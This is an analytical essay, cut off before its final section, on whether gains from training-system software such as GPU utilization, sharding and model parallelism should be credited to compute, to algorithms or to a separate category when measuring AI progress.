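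The utilization figures for Llama 3 can be checked against its training time. Meta used 30.84 million GPU hours to train the version with 405 billion parameters, and the 6ND formula estimates the training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing the compute by the GPU time gives about 35% of the GPUs' peak speed. This is roughly consistent with the reported utilization of 38% to 43%, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) puts the share of time spent on useful training at just over 90%.

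From 2019 to 2024, utilization roughly doubled for ordinary dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The low figures since then come from mixtures of experts, which do little arithmetic for the amount of data they move. Reflection AI may also have had less time to tune its system than Meta, which trained several generations of Llama. DeepSeek-V3, another mixture of experts, falls in between. Its GPU hours imply about 33% of the 16-bit peak, or 17% of the 8-bit peak.

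Epoch AI found that utilization grew by a factor of 1.1 a year across 22 models (90% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.2). Over six years that compounds to a factor of 1.8, but the interval runs from no change to a factor of 3. The other components of training compute grew faster, with the number of chips per run growing by a factor of 1.7 a year, the length of runs by 1.5 and the speed of each chip by 1.4. Epoch AI estimates that utilization accounts for about 7% of the growth in training compute, and leaves it out of its main analysis because the trend is small and rests on few models.

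Published runs may also have higher utilization than average. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) examined 608 training jobs that an NVIDIA research group ran on 8 to 5,888 H100 GPUs. Mean utilization was 25%, below the 35% to 50% that the researchers consider healthy.

### How the counting changes the percentage

Utilization depends on the peak speed used for comparison, as the 4-bit example for Rubin showed. Pedersen and colleagues tracked 711 hours of training for a mixture-of-experts model on 6,144 GB200 GPUs. The developers normally mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, but sometimes switched to 16 bits alone while looking for errors. With 16 bits alone, the useful work done per second stayed about the same, but reported utilization rose because the chips have a lower peak speed in 16 bits.

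Comparing every run with the 16-bit peak avoids this problem, but the resulting percentage no longer measures how busy the chip is. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures 4-bit training this way and warns that the result can exceed 100%. The percentage is still useful for comparing speeds on one chip.

Developers also differ in whether they count attention when calculating utilization. For a model with 8 billion parameters and sequences of 8,192 tokens, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* gives 45.0 billion FLOP per token for the weights, excluding the input embedding, and another 12.9 billion for attention. Including attention therefore raises the reported utilization by 29% without any change in speed. Reflection AI leaves attention out, but this doesn't explain Beam's low figure, because attention made up only about 2% of the total in pretraining. Each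 pretraining sequence packed several documents together, and tokens used information only from their own document. The omission probably matters more for the later stages of training with longer texts, where utilization was 13.7% at a context of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000.

Some reported utilization figures are wrong. One of the jobs that Pedersen and colleagues examined, a mixture of experts on 288 GPUs, had a reported utilization of 54%, among the highest in the group. Counters on the chips measured only 26%. The model compressed each token's data from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts, but the software calculated the FLOP as if the experts worked on all 2,048. The corrected figure was 18%. This error or a similar one affected 82 of the 608 jobs. Such errors are especially likely with new architectures, because someone has to update the FLOP formula by hand.

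Utilization also usually excludes the time when nothing is running. Beam's 21% applies once a run has settled down. After each restart, the chips typically took 34 minutes to reach 90% of full speed, and including these periods lowers the average to 18%. Reflection AI reports that 77% of the 21.9 days went to steps that counted towards the final model. The rest went to failures, repeated work and 1.7 days in which the company used the cluster for something else. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives about 14% of peak for the whole period.

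Software can reduce these losses too. Reflection AI relaunched the run for the last fifth of the steps with fixes that included better detection of faulty hardware and a different schedule for saving progress. The productive share of time rose from 73% to 92%, so the run completed 1.26 times as much training per day. Neither a FLOP count nor the steady utilization figure would show this improvement.

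### Why a flat record can hide a lot of work

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that it takes constant work to keep utilization from falling as chips get faster and clusters get larger. If a company's cluster grows while its utilization stays the same, an outsider may notice the added compute but miss improvements in the software, since last year's software might have performed much worse on this year's cluster.

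Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024), at ByteDance and Peking University, built *MegaScale*, a training system based on Megatron-LM. They ran both systems on the same GPUs with a model of GPT-3's size, keeping the batch at 6,144 sequences because a larger one could slow learning.

| GPUs | Sequences per GPU | Utilization with Megatron-LM | Utilization with MegaScale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 2 | 48.7% | 59.1% |
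| 6,144 | 1 | 47.8% | 57.3% |
| 8,192 | 0.75 | 43.3% | 54.9% |
| 12,288 | 0.5 | 41.2% | 55.2% |

If a company moved from 3,072 GPUs running Megatron-LM one year to 12,288 GPUs running MegaScale the next, its utilization would rise from 48.7% to 55.2%, a factor of 1.13. Megatron-LM would reach only 41.2% on the larger cluster, so the better software would raise utilization there by a factor of 1.34. Measured in logarithms, more than half of that gain would offset the utilization lost by moving to the larger cluster.

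Utilization falls because each GPU has less to do in each step. If the batch size is fixed, using four times as many GPUs gives each one a quarter as much text to process, while much of the communication stays the same. A pipeline also has fewer micro-batches to fill it. Meta saw a smaller version of this effect with Llama 3, when utilization fell from 43% to 41% as it went from about 8,000 GPUs to 16,000 and kept the number of tokens per batch constant.

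Letting the batch grow with the cluster mostly avoids this decline. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues at Intel, 2026) reports a scaling efficiency of about 90% when going from 384 to 12,288 GPU tiles (parts of a GPU that work as separate chips) on the Aurora supercomputer. So 32 times as many tiles did about 29 times as much work per second. This figure doesn't measure utilization, because a system that uses 10% of its peak speed on a few chips and 9% on many also has a scaling efficiency of 90%.

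Chip speed has also grown faster than the bandwidth between chips. A V100 had a 16-bit peak of 125 teraFLOP/s, and Reflection AI puts the peak of each of its GPUs at 2,250 teraFLOP/s, 18 times as much. Within a server or rack, bandwidth rose from 300 GB/s to 1,800 GB/s per GPU, a factor of 6. Between servers or racks, it rose from 12.5 GB/s per link to 50 GB/s per GPU, a factor of 4. To stay equally busy, a chip now has to do 3 times as much arithmetic for each byte it exchanges with nearby chips, and 4.5 times as much for each byte it exchanges with distant ones.

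Hardware has offset part of this. Fast links connected 16 GPUs in each V100 server that Rajbhandari and colleagues used, and they connect 72 in each of Reflection AI's racks. Methods that exchange a lot of data, such as tensor and expert parallelism, can therefore spread over more chips before they need the slow links.

Latency, the delay before a message arrives, is a separate limit that more bandwidth doesn't remove. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives delays of up to tens of microseconds between distant GPUs. That matters little in a step that lasts several seconds, but steps have to become shorter as runs grow. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* predicts that 1,000 times the compute allows a batch only about 3 times as large. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a run of that size uses about 32 times the data, so it needs about 10 times as many steps. For the run to finish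 in the same number of days, each step has to take about a tenth of the time, even though a larger model usually has more layers for the data to pass through one after another. At some point the delays alone take up the whole step, and adding chips no longer helps.

Much of the work that keeps utilization up is mundane. Reflection AI found that one normalization routine occupied so much of each GPU that the transfers running alongside it stalled. Switching to another routine made every step 10% shorter. Jiang and colleagues noticed that utilization slowly declined during long runs. Python was clearing unused memory at irregular moments, so different GPUs fell behind at different times and the others had to wait for them. About 0.5% of the machines were also noticeably slower than the rest, which slowed the whole cluster to their pace.

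### Utilization gains from changing the model

Jiang and colleagues also added MegaScale's improvements one at a time, on 256 GPUs. Utilization rose from 47.7% to 65.3%, a factor of 1.37. Systems advances, mainly overlapping communication with computation and faster routines for individual operations, contributed a factor of 1.17. The other 1.17 came from three changes to the model or the optimizer:

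- The attention and feed-forward blocks of each layer take the same input, so they can run at the same time instead of one after the other.
- Each token draws on information from a limited number of recent tokens instead of the whole text.
- An optimizer called LAMB tolerates larger batches, which keep the pipeline full for longer.

All three change the calculation, and would normally count as changes to the algorithm. The researchers found comparable losses with and without them in a 13-billion-parameter model, so loss per FLOP hardly changed. A study of algorithmic progress would therefore not count them as progress either.

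A change can also do the reverse, saving FLOP but lowering utilization. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares mixtures of experts trained on 64 GPUs. Up to about 10²² FLOP, a model with 5.6 billion active parameters mostly reached a given loss with fewer FLOP than one with 7 to 8.5 billion. The comparison changed when each model's FLOP was divided by its utilization, which gives a figure proportional to GPU hours. A developer who pays for GPU hours might therefore choose a different model from one who considers only FLOP.

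### Contests for cost and speed

DAWNBench, a Stanford contest, had entrants train an image classifier as cheaply as possible to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a well-known model from 2015. This meant including the right label among the top five predictions for about 93% of images. Hernandez and Brown report that the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, within a year of the contest's announcement. They estimate that the FLOP needed for the same accuracy fell by a factor of 10.

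The factors of 184 and 10 cover different periods, so their ratio, 18, is only a rough estimate of the improvement in everything other than FLOP. OpenAI dates the FLOP reduction from January 2015 to May 2019, more than four years. The size of that reduction is also uncertain, because OpenAI lists it as a factor of 10 but gives the compute as 17 teraFLOP/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for its successor, a ratio of 23.

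Hernandez and Brown point out that the cost figure combines at least four things: fewer FLOP, better chips, cheaper cloud computing and higher utilization. General improvement in chips can't have contributed much in under a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* assumes that computing power per dollar grows 30% a year, which would account for a factor of 1.3. Most of the 184-fold drop in cost must therefore come from better use of existing chips and services, or from fewer FLOP. The starting point matters too, because the first entry was a benchmark for others to beat and nobody had tried very hard to make it cheap.

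MLPerf Training, an industry contest, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a given quality. An article by azinheidarshenas titled *Azure achieves record MLPerf training time for Llama 405B using 8,192-GPU cluster* reports that Microsoft's cloud service took just over seven minutes for Llama 3.1 405B. The contest requires far less training than Meta's original run, since 8,192 GB200 GPUs, even at their full 4-bit speed, could do less than 0.1% of that run's arithmetic in seven minutes.

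The result combines new chips, fast links, shorter number formats, better software and a very large cluster, so it can't show how much each contributed. The article also reports a scaling efficiency of 99.8%, but this is for weak scaling, in which the amount of work grows with the cluster. Jiang and colleagues kept the batch size fixed, which is a harder test and closer to the choice developers face.

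Comparisons on fixed hardware isolate the effect of software. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) trained a model with 30 billion parameters on the same 64 A100 GPUs in many different layouts. The best took 72 seconds per step and reached 62% utilization, while the slowest took 95.5 seconds and reached 47%. Both used four pipeline stages and one sequence per micro-batch, and they differed only in how many chips shared each layer. Several other layouts ran out of memory, so their utilization was zero. An average over only the layouts that worked would miss the difference between fitting in memory and running out, which matters most for the memory methods.

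Gains on fixed hardware can also come from correcting a mistake. In one case that Pedersen and colleagues describe, a robotics team had left a debugging option on, which made 256 GPUs check every exchange of data through the much slower CPUs. Nobody would call switching it off an advance, but doing so made training about 2.5 times as efficient, a gain as large as many estimates of several years' progress in systems software.

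### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The model may use at most about 124 million parameters per token and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text. Contestants publish their code and training logs, so readers can estimate how many FLOP each record run took and compare the fall in FLOP with the fall in time.

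From 2024 to 2026, improvements that didn't reduce FLOP made training only about 1.1 times as fast. Nearly all the rest of the speedup came from using fewer FLOP. Architecture was the most important change in the largest share of records, ahead of optimizers, systems and other categories. Both results are approximate, because AI models estimated the FLOP and sorted the records, and each record went into a single category even if it combined several changes.

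The contest gives systems advances unusually little room to help, so this result is only weak evidence that a FLOP count misses very little. The model states take up only about 2 GB, so entrants don't need sharding, pipeline parallelism or tensor parallelism. The eight GPUs are in one server and exchange data quickly. The first record also started from software that already had FlashAttention and other well-known optimizations, which left less to gain. The difference between time and FLOP was larger in a second track for models with about 350 million parameters, though FLOP still explained most of the progress there.

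Systems improvements did produce small gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mentions that contestants once gained 9% just by installing a newer version of PyTorch.

### Splitting up the savings

The table shows three attempts to divide the total saving since GPT-2 or GPT-3 into its causes. The factors in each column should multiply to roughly the total.

| Cause | GPT-3's level, 2020 to 2024 | Largest GPT-2, 2019 to 2024 | GPT-2's level, 2019 to 2026 |
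|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing power | not included | 10 | 6 |
| Learning algorithms | 72 | not separated | 5 |
| Data and how it is used | 2.2 | 3 | 8 |
| Systems software | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 413 times less hardware | 74 times cheaper | 600 times cheaper |

All three attribute a factor of about 2.5 to systems software. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one figure is what was left after accounting for other factors and the other two are judgments.

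The last column comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. OpenAI trained GPT-2 for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices, at $8 an hour each, for about $43,000. In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tasks with a program called nanochat, which took three hours on eight H100s and cost $73. The two costs are reasonably well known, but the split into factors of 6, 5, 2.5 and 8 is a guess, which the essay presents as a plausibility check.

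Published chip speeds confirm the first factor. Google rated a TPU v3 device at 420 teraFLOP/s, so OpenAI paid for up to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Karpathy's 24 GPU hours could have supplied at most 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at 16-bit precision, about 95 times less. Since the total cost fell by a factor of 589, the price per potential FLOP fell by a factor of 6.2. The other three causes together must account for the remaining factor of about 95. The guesses for them multiply to 100, which is close, but guesses of 10, 2.5 and 4 would fit just as well.

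A rough estimate of GPT-2's utilization provides a weak check on the factor of 2.5. OpenAI never published how many tokens it used. If it used about 100 billion, as Karpathy has suggested, training took 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 11% of what the chips could have done. If we also assume that nanochat ran at 40%, utilization improved by a factor of 3.6. But the token count could be too high or too low by a factor of three, so the improvement could be anywhere from 1.2 to 11. That range is consistent with 2.5, but also with much larger and smaller factors.

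The middle column uses an earlier reproduction by Karpathy, who in 2024 spent $672 to train a model as good as the largest GPT-2. Dividing the original cost of $50,000 by 10 for cheaper computing power and by 3 for fewer FLOP gives about $1,670, which is 2.5 times what Karpathy spent. That remaining factor of 2.5 could come from better utilization or from errors in the other numbers. The factor of 10 seems likely to be too high, because it relies on a speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s for the H100, which is its 8-bit peak. If the model was trained in 16 bits, the right figure is 989 teraFLOP/s. Computing power then became only about 5.5 times cheaper, and the remaining factor grows to 4.5.

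The first column, from 2024, estimates what OpenAI would have needed at the time to train a model as capable as GPT-3. It measures hardware in GPU hours, adjusted for the chips' 16-bit speed so that faster chips don't count as savings. Nobody trained the model, and the estimate comes from repeatedly drawing a random value from a plausible range for each of six improvements and multiplying the values together. The median was 413 times less hardware and 170 times fewer FLOP, with a 27% chance that the hardware saving was more than 1,000-fold. One of the larger factors, 3.5, represents OpenAI's unpublished innovations, which outsiders can't check.

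The systems factor is the easiest of the six to test against later runs. GPT-3's utilization was 20%, so a 2.5-fold gain would raise it to about 49%, and the estimate's range of 1.7 to 3.3 corresponds to 33% to 65%. Llama 3 and MegaScale are within that range. DeepSeek-V3 is at its lower edge when measured against the 16-bit peak, and Beam is far below the range. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI would train a mixture of experts, and it multiplies the resulting FLOP savings by the full gain in utilization, though developers have so far found it hard to get both at once.

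Systems software could sometimes contribute more than a factor of 2.5. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that a careless first version of a training system might improve by a factor of 20, and that a factor of 3 might still be available after several months of work. It also stresses that these gains are limited because utilization can't exceed 100%. The maximum gain from GPT-3's 20% utilization, on the same chips and in the same number format, is a factor of 5.

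That ceiling applies only to models that developers can already train. The 2024 estimate starts from OpenAI's completed GPT-3 run, so its factor of 2.5 leaves out the methods that let OpenAI fit the model on its chips.

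## Should the credit go to algorithms, to compute or to a third category?

When better software lets the same chips do more useful work, an analyst can count the gain as extra compute or as better algorithms. Either is reasonable, as long as the gain isn't counted twice. Methods that let developers train larger models are harder to classify because they remove a limit on model size instead of multiplying the work the chips do. This is the main argument for giving them their own category.

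### The case for compute

If software raises utilization, the chips perform more FLOP in the same time, so the total for training compute already includes the gain. Adding it to algorithmic progress would count it twice.

Steven Byrnes shows how this can happen in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose Anthropic trains at 60% utilization and then buys more chips. Moving data between chips is harder in the larger cluster, so utilization falls to 40%. Engineers then improve the software and bring utilization back to 60%. They have made training 1.5 times as efficient and might report this as an algorithmic gain. The table assumes that the company had 10,000 chips and bought another 10,000.

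| Stage | Chips | Utilization | Equivalent chips at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| After the purchase | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 |
| After the software work | 20,000 | 60% | 12,000 |

The cluster ends up doing twice as much useful work as before the purchase, but an analyst who records twice the compute and a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain will conclude that effective compute tripled. The analyst can get the right total by crediting compute with the whole factor of 2, or by crediting the purchase with 1.33 and the software with 1.5. Byrnes prefers to credit compute, because utilization is the same at the end as at the start and only the amount of compute grew.

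These gains are also limited, which is another reason not to count them as algorithmic progress, which people often describe as a steady exponential trend. Starting from 40% utilization and 4-bit arithmetic, software could gain at most a factor of 2.5 from higher utilization and 4 from shorter numbers, or 10 in all. Even the factor of 4 would require 1-bit training to work as well as 4-bit training, on chips that run it four times as fast. At threefold a year, a common estimate of algorithmic progress, the factor of 10 would be used up in about two years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a similar example: kernels that are 50% efficient can only double in efficiency, while some other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude.

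The need to avoid double counting determines where an analyst enters a gain, but it doesn't identify the cause. Without the engineers, the company in the example would have got only a third more work from twice as many chips. A manager deciding whether to hire them would want to know about the factor of 1.5 they contributed, even if the company's accounts list it under compute.

The ceiling on utilization also doesn't determine how large a model can be. A 32 GB chip running at 100% of its peak speed still can't hold GPT-3. Memory has its own ceiling, which rises with the number of chips. Under data parallelism, *n* chips hold *n* copies of the model states, so removing the duplicates can make room for a model at most *n* times as large, or 1,024 times as large on 1,024 chips. The possible gain from utilization doesn't depend on the number of chips.

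At first, the largest models developers could train were far smaller than their clusters' total memory could hold. Rajbhandari and colleagues raised the largest model that 128 GPUs could train from 1.4 billion to 13 billion parameters, which increased the size of one copy of the model states from 0.5% to 5% of the cluster's total memory.

### The case for algorithms

In ordinary usage, an algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and ZeRO, GPipe and activation checkpointing are all procedures that researchers devised and published. They spread as code, so when PyTorch added full sharding, anyone with a group of suitable GPUs could train larger models on them without buying anything. Computer scientists judge algorithms by how much memory they need as well as by how many steps they take, and activation checkpointing saves memory by taking more steps.

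Other fields measure algorithmic progress by running time on fixed hardware. Hernandez and Brown cite a benchmark of 1,892 industrial and academic optimization problems, on which commercial software became twice as fast every 13 months for 21 years. That compounds to a factor of nearly 700,000, compared with about 1,500 from better chips. The head of a company selling such software designed the benchmark, so it may overstate the software's gains. Hernandez and Brown still treat the trend as algorithmic progress. Because the benchmark measures time, it would include any gain from using memory or processors better, which their own count of FLOP for image classifiers would leave out.

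AI developers sometimes use the broader meaning too. In his 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei calls any innovation that makes training cheaper a "compute multiplier". With a multiplier of 2, a result that used to cost $10 million costs $5 million. Multipliers can come from changing the model's architecture or from running the model more efficiently on its hardware. Amodei writes that companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. By this definition, sharding and the Transformer are both compute multipliers.

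Amodei adds that new chips have the same effect, which makes the essay's estimate of the rate of progress easy to misread. The estimate starts from 1.68-fold a year, from a 2020 paper by Amodei's team. This matches the 16-month halving time Hernandez and Brown found. Amodei notes that the figure leaves out efficiency and hardware and that progress has probably sped up, and guesses that the rate is now about fourfold a year.

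Byrnes reads this as a claim about algorithms alone. Fourfold growth a year for seven years would be a factor of about 16,000, which Byrnes finds impossible to believe and suspects involves double counting. But the fourfold rate seems to include better hardware, so multiplying it by the growth in training compute would count better chips twice. If computing power per dollar grew 30% a year, hardware would account for a factor of about 6 over seven years, leaving about 2,600, or less if progress was slower in the earlier years. The 2,600 is still far more than the factor of 100 that Byrnes attributes to algorithms, data and systems software together since GPT-2.

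The 2024 estimate that OpenAI could match GPT-3 with 413 times less hardware also counts systems software as part of efficiency. It breaks effective compute into six factors, of which three determine how much hardware a company uses (the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run) and three determine how much it needs (utilization, algorithmic efficiency and data quality). Moving utilization to the first group changes the measure from hardware to FLOP and reduces the saving from 413-fold to 170-fold. Gains from shorter number formats move with utilization, because a FLOP count excludes both.

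Even careful writers switch between measuring training compute and measuring training time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability, but its example is the time needed to reach GPT-2's loss, which it says algorithmic progress cut by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A faster kernel reduces training time but not the amount of compute needed, so it counts as algorithmic progress in the example but not under the definition.

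Measuring by hardware is problematic because the answer depends on which hardware stays fixed. Compared with Megatron-LM, MegaScale saves a factor of 1.21 on 3,072 GPUs and 1.34 on 12,288. Training in 4 bits saves nothing on a chip without 4-bit circuits. Sharding makes it possible to train GPT-3 on 32 GB chips, but would add nothing on a single chip with 3 TB of memory. A commenter on Byrnes's essay says that new hardware always needs some new optimization, which makes progress in chips very hard to separate from progress in the software that runs on them.

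Counting FLOP only partly avoids this problem. Reaching a given loss takes about the same number of FLOP on any chip that can run the training, so researchers can compare results from different clusters. But Gundlach and colleagues found that measured progress in FLOP efficiency also depends on which older algorithm researchers use for comparison. If that doesn't disqualify FLOP efficiency as a measure, dependence on the hardware shouldn't disqualify savings in GPU hours, though both need a stated baseline.

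### The case for a third category

Hernandez and Brown came close to proposing a third category in their footnote on spending and parallelization. It separates the financial limit on how many GPUs a researcher can get from the scientific limit on how many can be used on one problem. The lower of these limits determines how many GPUs are used.

GPT-3's batch size would have limited data parallelism to 1,536 of OpenAI's roughly 10,000 GPUs. Buying more GPUs would not have helped, but a better way to divide the work could have put 6.5 times as many to use. A university with 100 GPUs and the same batch size would be limited by its budget instead, so it would benefit from more money but not from a better way to divide the work. A record of training compute shows how many GPUs a run used, but not whether parallelism or budget kept it from using more.

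*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes a similar gap in models of research. A factory with twice the inputs can make at least twice as many goods by repeating the same process, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work mostly produces nothing new. Trammell therefore treats the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine work as a separate parameter. Chips are a reasonable parallel, because two chips can always train two small models, but training one model of twice the size requires a method for dividing it.

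On a graph of performance against training compute, better software usually shifts the whole curve, so that the same performance takes less compute. In a note to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho describes an exception. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one and reaches a given performance with much less compute of its own. But it can only gain capabilities the larger model already has, so distillation doesn't help a company get past its best model. Sharding and model parallelism, by contrast, let developers move further along the curve without shifting it.

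Byrnes already puts some methods that work around memory limits in a separate category, for innovations that unlock long contexts. A Transformer could in principle read a text of any length, but beyond a fairly short length, the original design needs so much memory that utilization falls to almost nothing. Later designs store less for each token, which makes long texts practical. Byrnes considers these innovations very important but doesn't know how to quantify their effect.

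The same essay, however, lists parallelism under "optimizations", with FlashAttention and shorter number formats, as a kind of gain that always has a ceiling. That seems inconsistent. With plain data parallelism on 32 GB chips, utilization for a model of GPT-3's size is zero because the run can't start. If long-context methods belong in their own category for this reason, so do sharding and model parallelism.

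A separate category would give up the convenience of a single number for effective compute. It could also become a catch-all for whatever is hard to measure. Gundlach and colleagues mention normalization methods and learning-rate schedules that save few FLOP but make training more stable and reliable, and these enable larger runs too. Memory methods at least have an obvious unit, the number of parameters that a given cluster can train. But that number also rises when manufacturers put more memory on each chip, so a third category would still mix hardware and software contributions.

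### How economists handle the same problem

Economists have argued since the 1950s about how much growth comes from technology and how much from investment. Their standard method, growth accounting, subtracts the contribution of inputs from the growth of output:

residual = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth).

The shares are the fractions of income that go to capital and to labour. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, reports that US private business output grew 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1996, while capital services grew 3.7% and labour input 1.4%. If capital's share is 35%, which is roughly what these figures imply, capital contributes 1.3 percentage points of the growth and labour 0.9, leaving a residual of 1.2 points.

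Economists often call the residual "technical change", but it also includes measurement errors and anything else they left out. According to Baily (2023), Robert Solow found in 1957 that about 80% of the growth in labour productivity came from the residual.

Solow soon worried that this result understated the role of investment. His 2001 retrospective, *After "Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function"*, gives the example of jet engines, which can't raise productivity until airlines buy jets. Economists call such technology embodied because it takes effect only through new equipment. Firms can fit other technology to their old equipment at little expense, and Solow mentions that much of chemical engineering is said to work this way.

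Among the memory methods, training in 4 bits is embodied in hardware, since it saves time only on chips with 4-bit circuits. Sharding is closer to a retrofit, since Microsoft's researchers used it to increase what GPUs already on sale could do.

The choice between counting FLOP and counting GPU hours resembles one that economists face when they measure capital. They can count the machines that firms own or the work the machines do, and Solow describes efforts to find out how many hours a week machines run. If a factory runs its machines for longer, the first measure shows higher productivity and the second shows more capital. Similarly, software that raises an AI company's GPU utilization looks like better technology if the input is GPU hours, and like more compute if the input is FLOP.

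More data also don't always settle the matter. Solow compares an economy in which machines get cheaper with one in which they get better. An economist who sees only totals and price indexes can't tell the two apart. For decades, economists also found little trace of embodied technology in the data, though the idea seemed plainly right. One reason is that its effect appears through changes in the average age of equipment, which hardly varies when investment is steady. Memory methods have likewise improved as clusters have grown, so a trend fitted to published models can't separate the two effects. Jiang and colleagues could separate them because they ran old and new software on the same clusters.

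The comparison with growth accounting fails in one important respect, because income shares can't sensibly be used to weight chips against sharding. They can serve as weights for capital and labour because, in theory, they show how much output would change with slightly more of either. That works best when a firm can replace a little of one with a little of the other. A developer can't make up for too few chips with more sharding, or for having no way to split a model with more chips. Sharding code is also free to download, so it has no income share. Using prices to assign credit may even reward the wrong party. Solow doubts that whoever profits from better equipment is necessarily the source of the improvement, and free software that makes 10,000 GPUs useful for one model probably increases the GPU maker's sales.

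### Dividing credit between inputs that need each other

Suppose a developer goes from one 32 GB chip to 100 and also adopts full sharding. At 16 bytes per parameter, and ignoring activations, one chip can train a model of 2 billion parameters. With 100 chips and plain data parallelism, the limit is still 2 billion. Sharding on one chip doesn't raise it either, since there are no other chips to shard across. With 100 chips and full sharding, the limit is 200 billion.

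Each input has a factor of 1 without the other and 100 with it, so neither has a single factor of its own. Separate factors should multiply to the combined gain of 100, but these give either 1 × 1 = 1 or 100 × 100 = 10,000. Gundlach and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. They scaled down the separate gains of several innovations to match the combined total, keeping their relative sizes on a logarithmic scale.

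A more general solution is to use Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over every possible order of adding the inputs. Chips and sharding can be added in two orders, and whichever comes second gets credit for the full factor of 100. Averaging on a logarithmic scale credits each with a factor of 10.

Shapley values can also divide an improvement in loss. Under the revised scaling law in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a developer with 10²¹ FLOP and a limit of 1.4 billion parameters can reach a loss of 2.320. With 10²³ FLOP and no limit on model size, the loss falls to 2.032, an improvement of 0.288. The table divides this improvement between the extra compute and the ability to split models across chips.

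| Order | Improvement from compute | Improvement from splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 0.151 | 0.137 |
| Splitting first | 0.274 | 0.014 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.213 | 0.076 |

Splitting gets 5% of the credit if it comes first, 48% if it comes second and 26% on average. A study that measures only efficiency per FLOP would give it no credit. The share grows with the scale of the run. If the larger budget is 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²³, the average rises to 30%.

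The 26% is a fair summary of the two orders, but it doesn't show what caused the improvement, and it can change with how an analyst lists the inputs. The 100 chips in the example also need a network to connect them. If the analyst lists the network as a third necessary input, each input gets a factor of 4.6, the cube root of 100. Sharding's factor then drops from 10 to 4.6, while hardware's rises from 10 to 21.5 for the chips and network together, even though the system is the same.

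### A ledger with separate entries

An alternative is to record what changed without dividing the credit. The earlier formula for effective compute can stay as it is, with one condition added:

effective compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilization × efficiency per FLOP, provided that N ≤ N_max.

N is the number of parameters in the planned model, and N_max is the largest number that the cluster and its software can train. If N exceeds N_max, the developer has to choose a smaller model, and the scaling law gives the effect on the loss. This condition captures the effect that a product of factors leaves out. It also avoids the infinite gains that appear when no amount of compute would let a small model catch up. In such extreme cases, Hernandez and Brown recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute, because a single enormous factor may not mean much.

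The table shows how such a ledger would record the four groups of methods, using results from the original and later tests. Utilization counts only required FLOP.

| Method | Feasible model size | Utilization | Efficiency per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor and pipeline parallelism | One copy of a trillion-parameter model spread over 512 GPUs | Lower, because chips wait for data; 18% of the time idle with 8 stages and 32 micro-batches | 1, or more if the alternative is an oversized batch |
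| Sharding | From 1.4 billion to 13 billion parameters on 128 GPUs | Speed per GPU more than doubled in the same test | 1 |
| Activation checkpointing | GPT-2's activations reduced from 60 GB to about 8 GB | About 0.75 times as high with full recomputation, 0.96 to 0.98 times with the selective kind | 1 |
| Mixed precision | Activations halved at 16 bits, model states unchanged | Up to twice as high for each halving of the bits, against a fixed peak speed | About 1 at 16 bits, above 0.95 at 8 bits, roughly 0.73 to 0.92 or more at 4 bits |

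Most of these methods save memory but lose some speed. Sharding improved both memory use and speed in the test with 128 GPUs. A FLOP count would show only the last column, where the entries are close to 1 or slightly below it. 4-bit training has the lowest efficiency per FLOP, but it can also bring one of the larger gains in speed.

To keep the entries comparable, analysts would have to name the hardware in each one, since the same method can matter a great deal on one chip and not at all on another. They would also have to measure utilization against the peak speed for a fixed number format. Otherwise, a company that switches from 8 bits to 4 would seem to have made no progress in software. Finally, they would have to list the other methods already in use. For example, the 1.4 billion parameters in the row for sharding depend on activation checkpointing.

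The ledger can also separate hardware from software within N_max. Ignoring activations,

N_max = n × M × s / 16,

where n is the number of chips, M is the memory of each in bytes, and s is the share of the total memory that can hold model states without duplicates. Under data parallelism, s is 1/n, so the number of chips cancels out. Under full sharding, s is close to 1.

This formula has the same weakness as a record of utilization. If a developer goes from one chip to 100 and adopts full sharding, s is 1 before and after, so the whole hundredfold gain is attributed to n, the number of chips. Without sharding, s would have dropped to 0.01. The software prevented a loss, as the engineers did when they brought utilization back to 60%, but a comparison of the two years would show no change in s.

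## What does the choice change for forecasts and policy?

Whether systems advances count as algorithmic progress matters most when one input is fixed or restricted. Some forecasters ask how fast AI could improve on existing chips. Lawmakers set thresholds in FLOP, and export controls restrict chips. Each case calls for a different measure of progress.

### Forecasts with fixed hardware

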